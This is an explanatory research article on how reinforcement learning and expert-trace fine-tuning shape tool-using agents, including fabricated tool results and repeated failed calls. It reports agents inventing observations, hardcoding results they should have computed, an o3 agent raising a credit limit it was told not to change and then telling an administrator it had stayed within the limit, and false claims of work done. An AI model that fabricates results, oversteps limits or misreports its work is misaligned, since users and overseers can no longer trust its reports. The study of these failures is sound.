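# Redundant and simulated steps in tool-using agents trained with reinforcement learning, and the effect of training on expert traces first

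## How tool-using agents work and how they are trained

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to other programs, such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter, which run when the model writes a request for them. Without tools, a language model only produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so it can't look up today's prices or move a file. Developers increasingly train models to use tools by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

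Tool-using agents trained with reinforcement learning get a lot done, but they also waste steps and fake them. An agent may resend a failed request unchanged, make ten requests where one would do, or write down a result without calling any tool. A common remedy is to have the model imitate good examples before reinforcement learning starts. Whether that should help depends on what the model does when it "uses a tool", which is less than the phrase implies.

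### The loop

A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a tool and gives its arguments. A program outside the model, called the harness, executes the call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

The harness first gives the model the task and a description of each tool. The model writes until it has completed a call. The harness then stops generation, runs the call, and adds the text that the tool returned, called the observation, to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before producing its next token. The model continues with another call or a final answer. A trace (many papers write "trajectory") is the full record of one attempt, including the model's text, the calls, the observations and the answer.

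*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains models to use a search engine and gives the loop as an algorithm. The model writes its query between an opening and a closing tag. When it writes the closing tag, generation stops and the harness runs the query, inserts the results between another pair of tags and lets the model resume. The attempt ends when the model writes an answer between answer tags or uses up a fixed budget of actions. If the model stops without writing a query or an answer, the harness appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and generation continues as though the model had written this itself.

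A model can write a tool's reply itself because the reply belongs to the same stream of tokens as the model's own output. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the Harmony format for its gpt-oss models shows a whole exchange about the weather in San Francisco as a single string containing the question, the model's reasoning, the call and the tool's reply, with special markers between them. One marker signals that a call is complete and that the harness should stop the model there. Only the harness, by stopping the model, ensures that the tokens after a call come from a real tool.

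A lesson in Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library* shows what happens when the harness doesn't interrupt the model. An ordinary chat model, Llama 4 Scout, received a question about London's weather and could write up to 200 tokens without interruption. It wrote a correct call to a weather tool, then the word "Observation", then a report of partly cloudy skies and 12°C, and then a final answer repeating that report, although no tool had run. In a second try with the same model, the harness stopped generation at "Observation:", ran a stand-in weather function and inserted its output, which the model used in its answer. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, traces many invented results to a test harness that also failed to stop the model at this point. A stopping rule doesn't prevent all invented results, because a model can still skip the call and put a made-up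 figure in its answer.

### One task, four attempts

Suppose an agent has to choose the cheapest of three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, for 40 units of a part. It has one tool, `get_quote`, which takes a list of suppliers and a quantity and returns each supplier's total price. (Tools that take lists are ordinary; OpenAI's guide includes one that fetches the weather for several cities at once.) The true totals are 208 euros from Alder, 190 from Birch and 196 from Cedar. Here are four ways the attempt might go.

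| Attempt | Calls the model writes | Observations | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list call | `get_quote(["Alder", "Birch", "Cedar"], 40)` | 208, 190, 196 | Birch, 190 euros |
| Single calls, then repeats | `get_quote(["Alder"], 40)`, the same for Birch and for Cedar, then Alder and Birch again | 208, 190, 196, 208, 190 | Birch, 190 euros |
| The same malformed call | `get_quote("Alder, Birch, Cedar", "forty")`, five times | "quantity must be a whole number", five times | None: the attempt hits its limit on calls |
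| Invented quotes | None | None: the model itself writes 184, 192, 204 | Alder, 184 euros |

The second attempt gets the right answer with five calls when one would have been enough. Its last two calls are redundant in the strictest sense because they add no information or effect that the task needs. The three single calls before them each add something new, so the waste there comes from the plan rather than from any one call.

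In the third attempt, the tool rejects the arguments and the model receives the error message as an observation. This is also standard practice in training. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* recommends that tools raise errors, which the training software catches and passes back to the model as a tool response. The explanation of what went wrong is therefore in the context each time the model repeats the bad call.

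The invented quotes are a fabricated result, meaning a tool result, data value or completed action that the model reports although no executed call produced it. A buyer who sees only final answers cannot tell this attempt from a good one. The answer will sometimes be right, because an agent that picks blindly among three suppliers will name the cheapest about a third of the time.

### Imitating expert traces

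Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example text token by token. For agents the examples are expert traces, which come from a stronger model or a person and usually record only attempts that succeeded. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative log-probability of the expert's tokens. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used piece of training software, gives the basic formula; with a mask added, it reads

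$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the trace, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to that token. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the rest. A token that counts adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training therefore changes the model most where it would have done something different from the expert, such as ending a list after one supplier when the expert wrote a comma and added a second.

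The mask is normally 0 on every observation, because a tool wrote those tokens. Lambert writes in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* that the model "must not learn to predict the external system". Masked tokens stay in the context, so the model still learns to answer "Birch" after reading the three quotes, but it is not trained to predict that Birch will charge 190. For data stored as conversations, Hugging Face's trainer includes every token in the loss unless the user supplies a mask or turns on an option that restricts the loss to the model's own messages. A run that does neither would train the model to write tool results.

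Many training recipes include a short stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning, often called a cold start, though some papers use that phrase for starting reinforcement learning without SFT. "Supervised pre-training" of an agent also means this SFT stage, not the general pre-training on web text that every language model goes through first.

### Outcome rewards and GRPO

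Reinforcement learning needs no expert examples. It treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, and adjusts those probabilities according to how the model's own attempts turn out. The usual score is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer or end state, not on the steps taken. Jin and colleagues rewarded their search agents only for answers that exactly matched the reference. The Hugging Face guide also recommends outcome rewards ("Check the final state, not the path") because they leave the model free to find its own strategies. In the guide's experiments with Wordle and Sudoku, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gave a cleaner signal than partial credit.

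Some recipes also reward the tool calls themselves. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.1 to the reward for each tool call, and caps the bonus to stop the model from making calls just to raise its reward. Under that rule, the supplier attempt with needless repeated calls would score higher than the attempt with a single list call, at least until the bonus reached the cap.

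A reward has to become a change in the model's weights. The most common method for agents, according to Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced for mathematics. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO scores each one against the rest of its group. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives the resulting score, the advantage of attempt $i$, as

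$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is that attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Take the four supplier attempts as a group. The first two name Birch and earn 1 each; the other two earn 0. The mean is 0.5, every reward lies 0.5 away from it, and so the standard deviation (dividing by four, not three) is 0.5 as well. The advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of what the model wrote in the first two attempts and lowers it for the other two, within a limit on how far one update may move the model.

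*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) explains that when the reward depends only on the outcome, GRPO gives every token the model wrote in an attempt the same advantage. The two useless repeats therefore get the same +1 as the list call that was enough on its own, and any sensible planning before the malformed call gets −1. If the model had happened to invent a low price for Birch in the fourth attempt, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the invention would have earned about +0.58, the same as the two attempts in which the model really asked for quotes. This uniform credit matters more as traces get longer. Lambert notes that in the training of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model of July 2026, one attempt could span thousands of tool calls.

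Reinforcement learning uses a mask too. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, explains that without a mask, training would reward the model for memorizing database rows and add noise to the update from tokens the model didn't choose. The mask depends only on who wrote a token, so a price list that the model made up stays in the loss even if it looks like tool output, and it is weighted by the attempt's advantage.

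If all the attempts in a group score the same, the formula gives each an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that task. Before training, Yu and colleagues had the model attempt each of their 30,000 problems eight times and removed those it always or never solved. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages in groups with nearly uniform scores, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. For example, a lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of about 2.6. The original version of GRPO also divides each attempt's loss by the attempt's length, so a long failure, such as an agent sending the same bad call dozens of times, is penalized less per token than a short one. Hugging Face has dropped this division because it introduces a length bias.

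Some developers have stopped using group comparisons. Wolfe cites GLM-5.2, whose developers returned to PPO, an older method that trains a second model to estimate at each token how well an attempt is going. They switched because long agent tasks break into pieces that vary widely in number and length, which makes attempts hard to compare as a group.

### Created, inherited or removed

GRPO can only reinforce behaviour the model already produces. If no attempt in the group contains a list call, GRPO cannot favour one, however many calls it would save. SFT can teach the model to make list calls directly, but its loss measures how closely the model matches the expert, not whether it completes the task. It is therefore plausible that each kind of training fixes failures the other can't, and equally plausible that some failures remain after both.

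Examining only the finished agent doesn't show which failures reinforcement learning created, which were already present in the starting model, and which imitation removed. An invented quote looks the same whether the model learned to invent quotes during reinforcement learning or did so from the start. Telling these cases apart requires measurements before and after each stage of training, ideally with a second run that skips imitation.

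A model's low score before training can reflect an unfamiliar harness rather than a lack of skill at the task. Lambert describes an NVIDIA experiment that used GRPO to train the same model on the same tasks through two different harnesses, and tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair. Through the Codex harness, the score rose from 3.8 to 26.4. Through Qwen Code, which the model already knew how to use, it rose from 34.6 to 35.2. Lambert's interpretation is that the Codex run mostly taught the model to operate an unfamiliar harness rather than to repair software.

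## Tool results that no tool produced

An agent can fabricate a result in its trace, in a file, or in a statement about what it has done. In the supplier task, an invented observation is a price list that the model writes itself, either where the tool's reply belongs or directly in the answer. Calls that really ran can also produce invented data. For example, the model might type made-up prices into a script without ever calling `get_quote`, then run the script to save a file of quotes. A false report of an action is a message like "I've placed the order with Birch" when the agent has placed no order.

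Each of these needs a different check. An invented observation has no matching entry in the harness's log of executed calls, so comparing the trace with the log exposes it. Invented data passes that comparison because a call did run and the file does exist, so somebody has to read the script to catch it. Testing a claimed action requires checking the end state, in this case whether Birch received an order.

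### Stopping the model after a call

A stop sequence is a string that ends generation as soon as the model writes it, like "Observation:" in the London weather example. Stop sequences matter most in ReAct, an agent format in which the model writes its calls as ordinary text, using the labels "Action:", "Observation:" and, at the end, "Final Answer:".

With native function calling, the developer doesn't have to set a stop sequence, because the software that serves the model stops generation at the marker that closes each call.

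Gurram measured what happens when nothing stops the model. Thirteen agents worked with simulated tools, such as a weather service and a calendar, in a ReAct loop without a stop sequence. The harness also gave priority to final answers. If the model wrote an action and a final answer in one completion (one uninterrupted stretch of output), the harness accepted the answer, ended the attempt and never ran the action. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of traces reported a tool result although no tool had run. Seven of the thirteen show how much the models differed:

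| Model | Traces with a call | Inventions among traces without a call | Share of all traces with an invention (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | no such traces | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 24 of 28 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 28 of 30 | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 29 of 120 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 52 of 78 | 17.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 131 of 190 | 38.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 97 of 126 | 42.5% |

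The last column comes from a fixed rule, and the one before it from a language model acting as judge. The judge also flagged 96% of the traces that the rule flagged, but the rule found only about two thirds of the cases that the judge flagged, so the true rates are probably higher than the last column shows. There are no human labels yet to show which method is right where they disagree.

The traces come from an experiment in which Gurram swapped a wrong value into the agent's first call. The swap can't have caused the invented results, because in these traces the agent made no call to change. Gemini-2.0-Flash also invented results in 51% of its traces in a run without swaps.

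The nine proprietary models produced 469 traces with no executed call. In all but seven of these, the model had written a call but went on to give its final answer without stopping, so the harness discarded the call. In total, 272 of the 469 traces contained an invented result (summed from Gurram's counts). The missing stop sequence explains why no tool ran in these traces, but not why GPT-4.1-mini then invented a result nearly every time and GPT-4o-mini only about a quarter of the time.

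Another comparison suggests that the harness contributes to invented results. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of traces in this loop and in 93.5% under native function calling. These figures measure tool calls, not invented results, but across the thirteen models, the rate of finishing without a call closely tracked the rate of inventing a result.

Gurram tested whether simulated tools affect how often models answer confidently without a successful tool call. Four OpenAI models ran the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The share of such answers was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference within the margin Gurram had set in advance for treating them as equivalent.

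Ordinary scoring can miss invented tool results. On 306 traces from Gemini-2.0-Flash, a scorer that looked for words from the reference text gave 63.4%, because an invented weather report for Mumbai, for example, still contains the word "Mumbai". A checker that compared the executed calls and reported values with what the tools would have returned gave 5.6%. People were not reliably better than the word-matching scorer, as three annotators who saw only a description of each task accepted several answers that described a plausible result when no tool had run.

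Gurram suggests using native function calling, adding a stop sequence after the action, or having the harness reject any final answer that follows an action that never ran. A separate monitor checked for numbers in the answer that appeared in no observation, but it couldn't catch these cases because a trace without a call has no observations to compare.

### What masking leaves open

A stop sequence matters even more if the model has learned to write observations, as it does in supervised fine-tuning that doesn't mask the tool's tokens. If the stop sequence works, the user may never notice this behavior, because the harness interrupts the model before it writes the tool's reply. In a harness like Gurram's, the model can go on to write the reply itself.

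*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much the mask changes. Its goal was to train a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) to imitate its tools well. One version had an added loss on the observation tokens during SFT, and a second did not. Both then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate imitation. Late in training, the similarity between the model's imitations and the real tool outputs was 0.783 with the extra loss and 0.486 without it, where 1 is a perfect match.

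So training on observations makes a model better at fabricating tool output. The experiment doesn't measure how often either version would write an observation without being prompted to. The version with the mask still produced observations, though worse ones, which is consistent with the many cases of ordinary chat models inventing tool results. A mask removes one source of practice at writing tool output, but it doesn't make the model stop generating until the tool returns a result.

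### Invented data behind calls that ran

A correct harness does not prevent made-up results when the agent can write files. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to implement the methods from scratch and reproduce the numerical results. The agents' code really ran, in a sandbox. The instructions prohibited hardcoded outputs, which are results written into the program instead of computed by it.

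In several tasks, agents hardcoded results that a simulation should have produced. An agent wrote plausible simulation code, then hit an error or a calculation that didn't converge or took too long. Instead of finding the cause, it filled the required data files using a simplified formula, a hand-fitted curve or typed-in values. The files had the right names and columns, so the fabrication was hard to spot from them alone.

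One task required a density-matrix renormalization group calculation, a method for simulating chains of interacting quantum particles. The agent wrote most of the expected program, but the stage that should have refined the solution only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that made the figures bypassed the simulation and drew exponential curves with decay constants the agent had entered by hand. The numbers in several key figures were off by orders of magnitude.

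Qiu and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call instruction drift, in which the agent gradually departs from its initial rules over a long attempt. That is plausible, but they tested agents that were already trained and don't report how often the behaviour occurred, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning taught the shortcut. Office agents have also filled reports with dummy evidence, so the pattern isn't limited to physics.

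The scores show how well such work can pass a superficial check. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, got 92% for following the instructions and 78% for understanding the method, but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. A reward that checked only whether the requested files existed would have scored an invented file the same as a computed one.

### When a guess pays better than a call

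An outcome reward can favour invention even if it checks the answer properly. Here is an illustration using the supplier task, with assumed numbers. An agent that invents its quotes names the cheapest supplier one time in three. An agent that calls `get_quote` writes a valid call with probability $v$, and if the call is valid, it uses the result correctly 90% of the time. An invalid call earns nothing. Calling then succeeds with probability $0.9v$, so it beats guessing only if

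$$0.9v > \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad v > 0.37$$

Suppose the model starts out bad at writing calls, with $v = 0.3$. Calling succeeds 27% of the time, while guessing succeeds 33% of the time. GRPO therefore gives guesses a positive advantage on average and calls a negative one, so training makes calls rarer. This is one way an agent can stop using its tools. With $v = 0.95$, calling succeeds 85.5% of the time, and the same reward strongly favors calling.

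This is a good reason to expect imitation to help. Expert traces can raise $v$ before reinforcement learning begins to compare calls with guesses. Changes to the harness can raise $v$ too. Gurram's prompt named the tools but didn't specify their parameters, so many calls failed. When a re-run included the specifications, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5% without any training.

The threshold also depends on the task. If the agent must report Birch's exact price, a guess almost never succeeds, so calling the tool is better even when $v$ is low. On a yes-or-no question, a guess is right half the time, so $v$ has to exceed 0.56 for calling to be better. If the agent is allowed a second, independent try after an error, the threshold in the supplier task falls to about 0.21.

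So far the agent has either called or guessed. It could also call and guess only if the call fails:

| Strategy | Success at $v = 0.3$ | Success at $v = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the quotes | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Call, and admit failure if the call fails | 27.0% | 85.5% |
| Call, and invent the quotes if the call fails | 50.3% | 87.2% |

The last strategy scores highest at both values of $v$, and would do so at any value below 1. When the reward is 1 for the right supplier and 0 for everything else, an honest "I couldn't get the quotes" always scores 0, while an invented answer scores 1 a third of the time. Better tool calling makes these situations rarer, but inventing an answer still scores better when they occur. So it is unsurprising that some agents notice a fatal tool error and still invent an answer.

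A penalty for wrong answers could discourage guessing. If an admission of failure earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-c$, a guess earns $\frac{1}{3} - \frac{2}{3}c$ on average, which is negative when $c$ is above 0.5. The penalty would have to be larger for tasks that are easier to guess, but setting it too high could train the agent to give up on hard tasks.

### Training with and without a thinking step

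In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured fabrication before and after reinforcement learning, so their results can show whether training creates it. Their test has two parts with 296 queries each. In one, the user asks the model to use a particular tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user asks about the weather. The queries cannot be answered correctly without the missing tool, so the right response is to say that it is unavailable. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, judged the answers.

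Yin and colleagues used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on synthetic tasks that require several tools. Both versions had the same data, reward and settings, but one had to write out its reasoning before acting, while the other called tools without a thinking step. They also tried two remedies on the version that reasoned first.

| Model | Flagged, no tool available | Flagged, irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
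|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think, then act | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The model already failed about a third of the no-tool queries before training. Reinforcement learning made these failures far more common, but almost only in the run with a thinking step. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated more with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general.

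I would be a bad reading of the table, however, to treat the two runs as equal in everything but the thinking.

The run that reasoned first also learned much more, with its reward rising by 0.23, against 0.06 for the other run. It might have fabricated more tool results because it reasoned first, or because it had learned more thoroughly that every task calls for a tool. Comparing the two runs at the same reward would help separate these explanations.

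The judge's criteria also cover more than fabricated results. A model meets them if it makes up a restaurant's address, but also if it only tries to call the missing tool. In a real harness, that call would return an error message, and nothing false would have reached the user yet. The 90.2% therefore includes both invented results and calls to tools that don't exist.

A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the increase. The model that reasoned first fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following. Its score on a separate test of tool calls over several turns rose from 13.6 to 23.5, so it got better at using the tools it had even though it got worse at recognizing that it had none.

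Yin and colleagues also trained the same starting model without tools, using GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rate of flagged answers still rose on both parts of the test as training went on. They take this as a sign that rewarding confident reasoning encourages a model to fill gaps with plausible content. But every training task in both the mathematics run and the tool run had an answer, so the model was never rewarded for saying that it couldn't find one. This is a simpler possible explanation for the rise in both runs.

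Their evidence from distilled models is weaker. These are smaller models trained to imitate the output of a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The distilled Qwen model failed 74.3% of the no-tool queries, against 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the distilled Llama model failed 96.3%, against 62.5% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But DeepSeek built its distilled Qwen model on the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its distilled Llama model on Llama 3.1 8B without Meta's instruction training. Neither was built on the model it is compared with, so the gaps can't be attributed to distillation alone.

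Qwen3 offers a cleaner comparison, because users can switch its thinking on and off without changing the weights. Turning thinking on raised the 8-billion-parameter version's failure rate from 4.1% to 5.4% when it had no tool, about four more queries out of 296, and from 36.2% to 56.8% when it had an irrelevant tool. The 32-billion-parameter version's rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tool and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant one. All four rates rose, but most of the increases are small next to the jump to 90.2%. Larger models show the same modest pattern. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, failed 1.0% of the no-tool queries in its standard version and 4.4% in its thinking version.

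Yin and colleagues also examined the trained models' internal representations, though their findings do not yet establish a mechanism. After the mathematics training, representations of mathematics problems stayed close to the original (above 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), while those of tool queries fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. After the tool training, representations of tool tasks and mathematics problems drifted by similar amounts. A simple classifier using activity in the later layers could tell correct from hallucinated responses only about 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

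Warning the model not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide barely helped. The other remedy, preference training, used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In some pairs the tool was missing, and the better response was to admit this rather than make up a result. Other pairs favored calling an available tool over refusing to, to keep the model from becoming passive. DPO undid about three fifths of the rise in flagged answers on the no-tool queries, but also nearly half of the reward gain from reinforcement learning. The resulting model was still better at the task than the original model, but also more prone to fabrication.

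### Invented actions and results in frontier models

The best-known early case involves o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025 and has since retired. The research group Transluce tested a prerelease version that year and found that it often claimed to have taken actions it couldn't have taken, such as running code on a laptop. In its system card, or test report, for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI describes a related case that the evaluation group Apollo Research found. An agent had 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about the usage, it replied that it had stayed within the original allowance.

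The same card reports figures on invented facts, but not on invented tool results. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated at a rate of 0.33, compared with 0.16 for the earlier o1, but it also answered more questions correctly (0.59 versus 0.47). OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and incorrect. Something similar could be happening in the experiments with thinking, if reasoning makes a model more likely to attempt an answer.

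*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided hallucination on 84.8% of prompts that asked for a capability it lacked, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier models often wrote both the call and the tool's reply, as though a command line or a database had really run. Mythos Preview instead wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

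These percentages aren't comparable with those of Yin and colleagues, who used different prompts and a different judge. But they count against the claim in *The Reasoning Trap* that reducing fabrication unavoidably makes a model less useful. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, and it fabricated far less than its predecessors, though it still did so on about 15% of these prompts.

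False reports of work seem harder to get rid of. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the system card for a later Anthropic model, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several. Claude said it was monitoring pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) when it wasn't, and it fabricated a check of which model had produced a transcript. Mowshowitz reads these as cases where Claude could have done the work but didn't, so a missing tool doesn't seem to be the cause.

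### Simulating a tool on purpose

Cui and colleagues taught a model to imitate its tools because external calls are slow and the agent depends on them at every use. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learned with three kinds of tool: one that reads text in images, one that turns charts into tables, and one that locates objects and crops the image around them.

The training data started with questions that the model got wrong on its own and right once it saw the tool's output. A larger model arranged these into traces for supervised fine-tuning. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the harness at first returned the result of every tool call. Over 500 training steps, it returned fewer and fewer, until it returned none. Whenever it withheld a result, the model had to write the observation itself. The harness still ran the real tool without showing the model the output, and the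 model earned part of its reward for matching that output. A further loss trained the model to continue its reasoning as it would have with the real observation in its context.

The finished model averaged 74.3 on a set of image benchmarks without any tools at test time. A comparison model trained from the same SFT stage with ordinary GRPO and no tools averaged 70.8. Working without external tools was also 3.6 times as fast as working with them. When the harness cut off all tools at once halfway through training, instead of withdrawing them gradually, the average was only 72.5.

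Writing a tool's result without calling the tool can work only if the answer is already in the model's input. A text-reading tool extracts text that is already in the image, but a vision-language model often receives a reduced version of the image, in which small print may have disappeared. Cui and colleagues tested for this by running each tool on the reduced image. If the tool's output still led to the right answer, the tool was only processing information that the model also had. Otherwise, it was supplying information that the model lacked.

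In an earlier experiment with ordinary tool training, Cui and colleagues took the questions that a model trained without tools got wrong and measured the share that a model trained with tools could answer without using them. This share peaked at about 19% when the tool only did a computation, but stayed near 2%, which they regard as noise, when the tool supplied missing information. To handle missing information in the final method, they raised the image resolution where this restored the evidence and discarded the examples where it didn't.

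Nothing in the prompt determines what the supplier Birch will charge for 40 units, so a quote that the model produces without the tool is invented, however much the model has trained. The same goes for today's weather, a patient's record or the result of an experiment that nobody has run. When the prompt does contain the information needed, as with adding up a column of figures or reading a label in a photograph, a model may reasonably do the tool's work itself, provided that someone has checked its output against the real tool and can accept the remaining errors.

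The model in *Tool-to-Self* kept writing tool requests after it no longer had tools, and wrote the observations itself. This is harmless as private working, but if the agent tells a user that a text-reading tool returned the text, it is reporting a result that no tool produced, even if the text is correct.

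## Repeating a call that has already failed

In the supplier task, one agent sent `get_quote("Alder, Birch, Cedar", "forty")` five times, although the error message was in its context from the second try on.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested small models and found that they repeat a failed call mostly because they copy it from the context, where the harness leaves it, rather than because they misunderstand the error message.

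### Copying the failed call

A loop starts when the model writes a bad call and the harness appends both the call and the error to the context. Language models tend to repeat text they have just read, so the model becomes more likely to make the same call again. The error message should make a repeat less likely, but its effect is too small to compensate. If the model repeats the call, the harness appends a second copy, which further increases the chance of another repeat.

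Gumaan measured this by comparing the probability of the failed call before and after the failure. If $C$ is the context before the attempt, the "corrective gain" is

$$G = \log p(\text{call} \mid C) - \log p(\text{call} \mid C,\ \text{call},\ \text{error})$$

A positive $G$ means that recording the failure makes a repeat less likely, as intended. Gumaan computed $G$ for six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The study used the models as released and did no reinforcement learning. The models had twelve simulated office tools. Gumaan created failing calls by introducing a single error into correct ones, such as writing `contact_name` where the tool expects `name`, so that every model faced the same mistakes.

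$G$ was negative for all six models. It averaged −17.4 nats (units of natural logarithm), or about −1 nat per token, so each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as likely. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 6% to 54%. In 19% of cases, the failed call became what the model would have written next, up from zero before the failure. That figure was 43% for the smallest model and zero for two of the others.

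To separate copying from the effect of the error message, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The call was still 14.5 nats more likely than before the attempt, about 83% of the full effect. Restoring the real error made the call another 2.8 nats more likely, perhaps because an explanation of the mistake names the tool and the argument again. In a second test, three of the models repaired Python programs using real interpreter output. The error made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but the effect of copying was far stronger.

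Gumaan then varied how the harness recorded the failure. Again, none of these models had any reinforcement learning in the study.

| Change to the standard record | Change in log-probability of a repeat (nats) |
|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.28 (could be zero) |
| Longer message with a hint at the fix | −0.20 (could be zero) |
| Added instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 (could be zero) |
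| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| The call has failed twice | +3.33 |
| The call has failed three times | +4.03 |
| Short description in place of the failed call | −13.22 |

Adding a second copy of the failed call affected how often the agent repeated it, while better error messages made almost no difference. We would expect this if the agent is copying the earlier call, but it's hard to explain if the agent repeats the call because it doesn't understand the error.

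Having the failed call in the context raised the log-probability of the correct call by 4.3 nats on average, and that of the failed call by about 13 nats more, so copying did not raise all similar calls equally. The effect was also fairly specific to the exact call. The log-probability of the call under test was 13.7 nats lower when the context showed a different wrong call failing than when it showed that call itself.

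Larger models in the same family copied less, so the effect may weaken with size. Gumaan fitted a line that reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. The fit therefore can't be used to predict copying in models above 1.7 billion parameters.

### Six harnesses on the same tasks

The probe used mistakes that Gumaan had made for the models. In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B, again as released and with no reinforcement learning in the study, made its own. It worked on 24 office tasks for up to six steps each, always writing its most likely token. Gumaan ran the tasks under six harnesses:

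| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure exactly | Attempts that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim transcript (standard) | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Verbatim, plus "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Failed call described abstractly | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Verbatim, exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Abstract description, exact repeats blocked | 33% | 7% | 4% |

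An abstract description gives the tool's name and the kind of error, such as "an argument name was not recognised", but not the call itself. Blocking works during generation. If the model has written all but the last token of a call that already failed, the harness forbids that token.

Deleting the failed step was by far the worst fix. It restores the exact context in which the model made the mistake, so a model that always writes its most likely token will make it again. An agent that samples its tokens would sometimes avoid repeating the mistake.

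That result also limits what the probe can show, because the agent repeated itself far less with a record of the failure (31%) than without one (80%), whereas the probe suggests that a record encourages repeats. The two results are compatible because the probe's broken calls were never the model's first choice beforehand, so their probability had plenty of room to rise. When the agent makes its own mistake, the failed call is already its first choice, and almost any change to the context can only make a repeat less likely. The model can therefore repeat a call either by copying it from the context or by arriving at it again from the same task and tool descriptions.

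In one task, the agent had to save a converted distance to a file. It wrote `content=str(54.6806)`, which the tool couldn't accept, and sent the same call five times. When an abstract description replaced the earlier call, the agent still wrote that call five times, so it can't have been copying. When exact repeats were blocked, it kept the faulty argument and added pieces of the error message as another argument.

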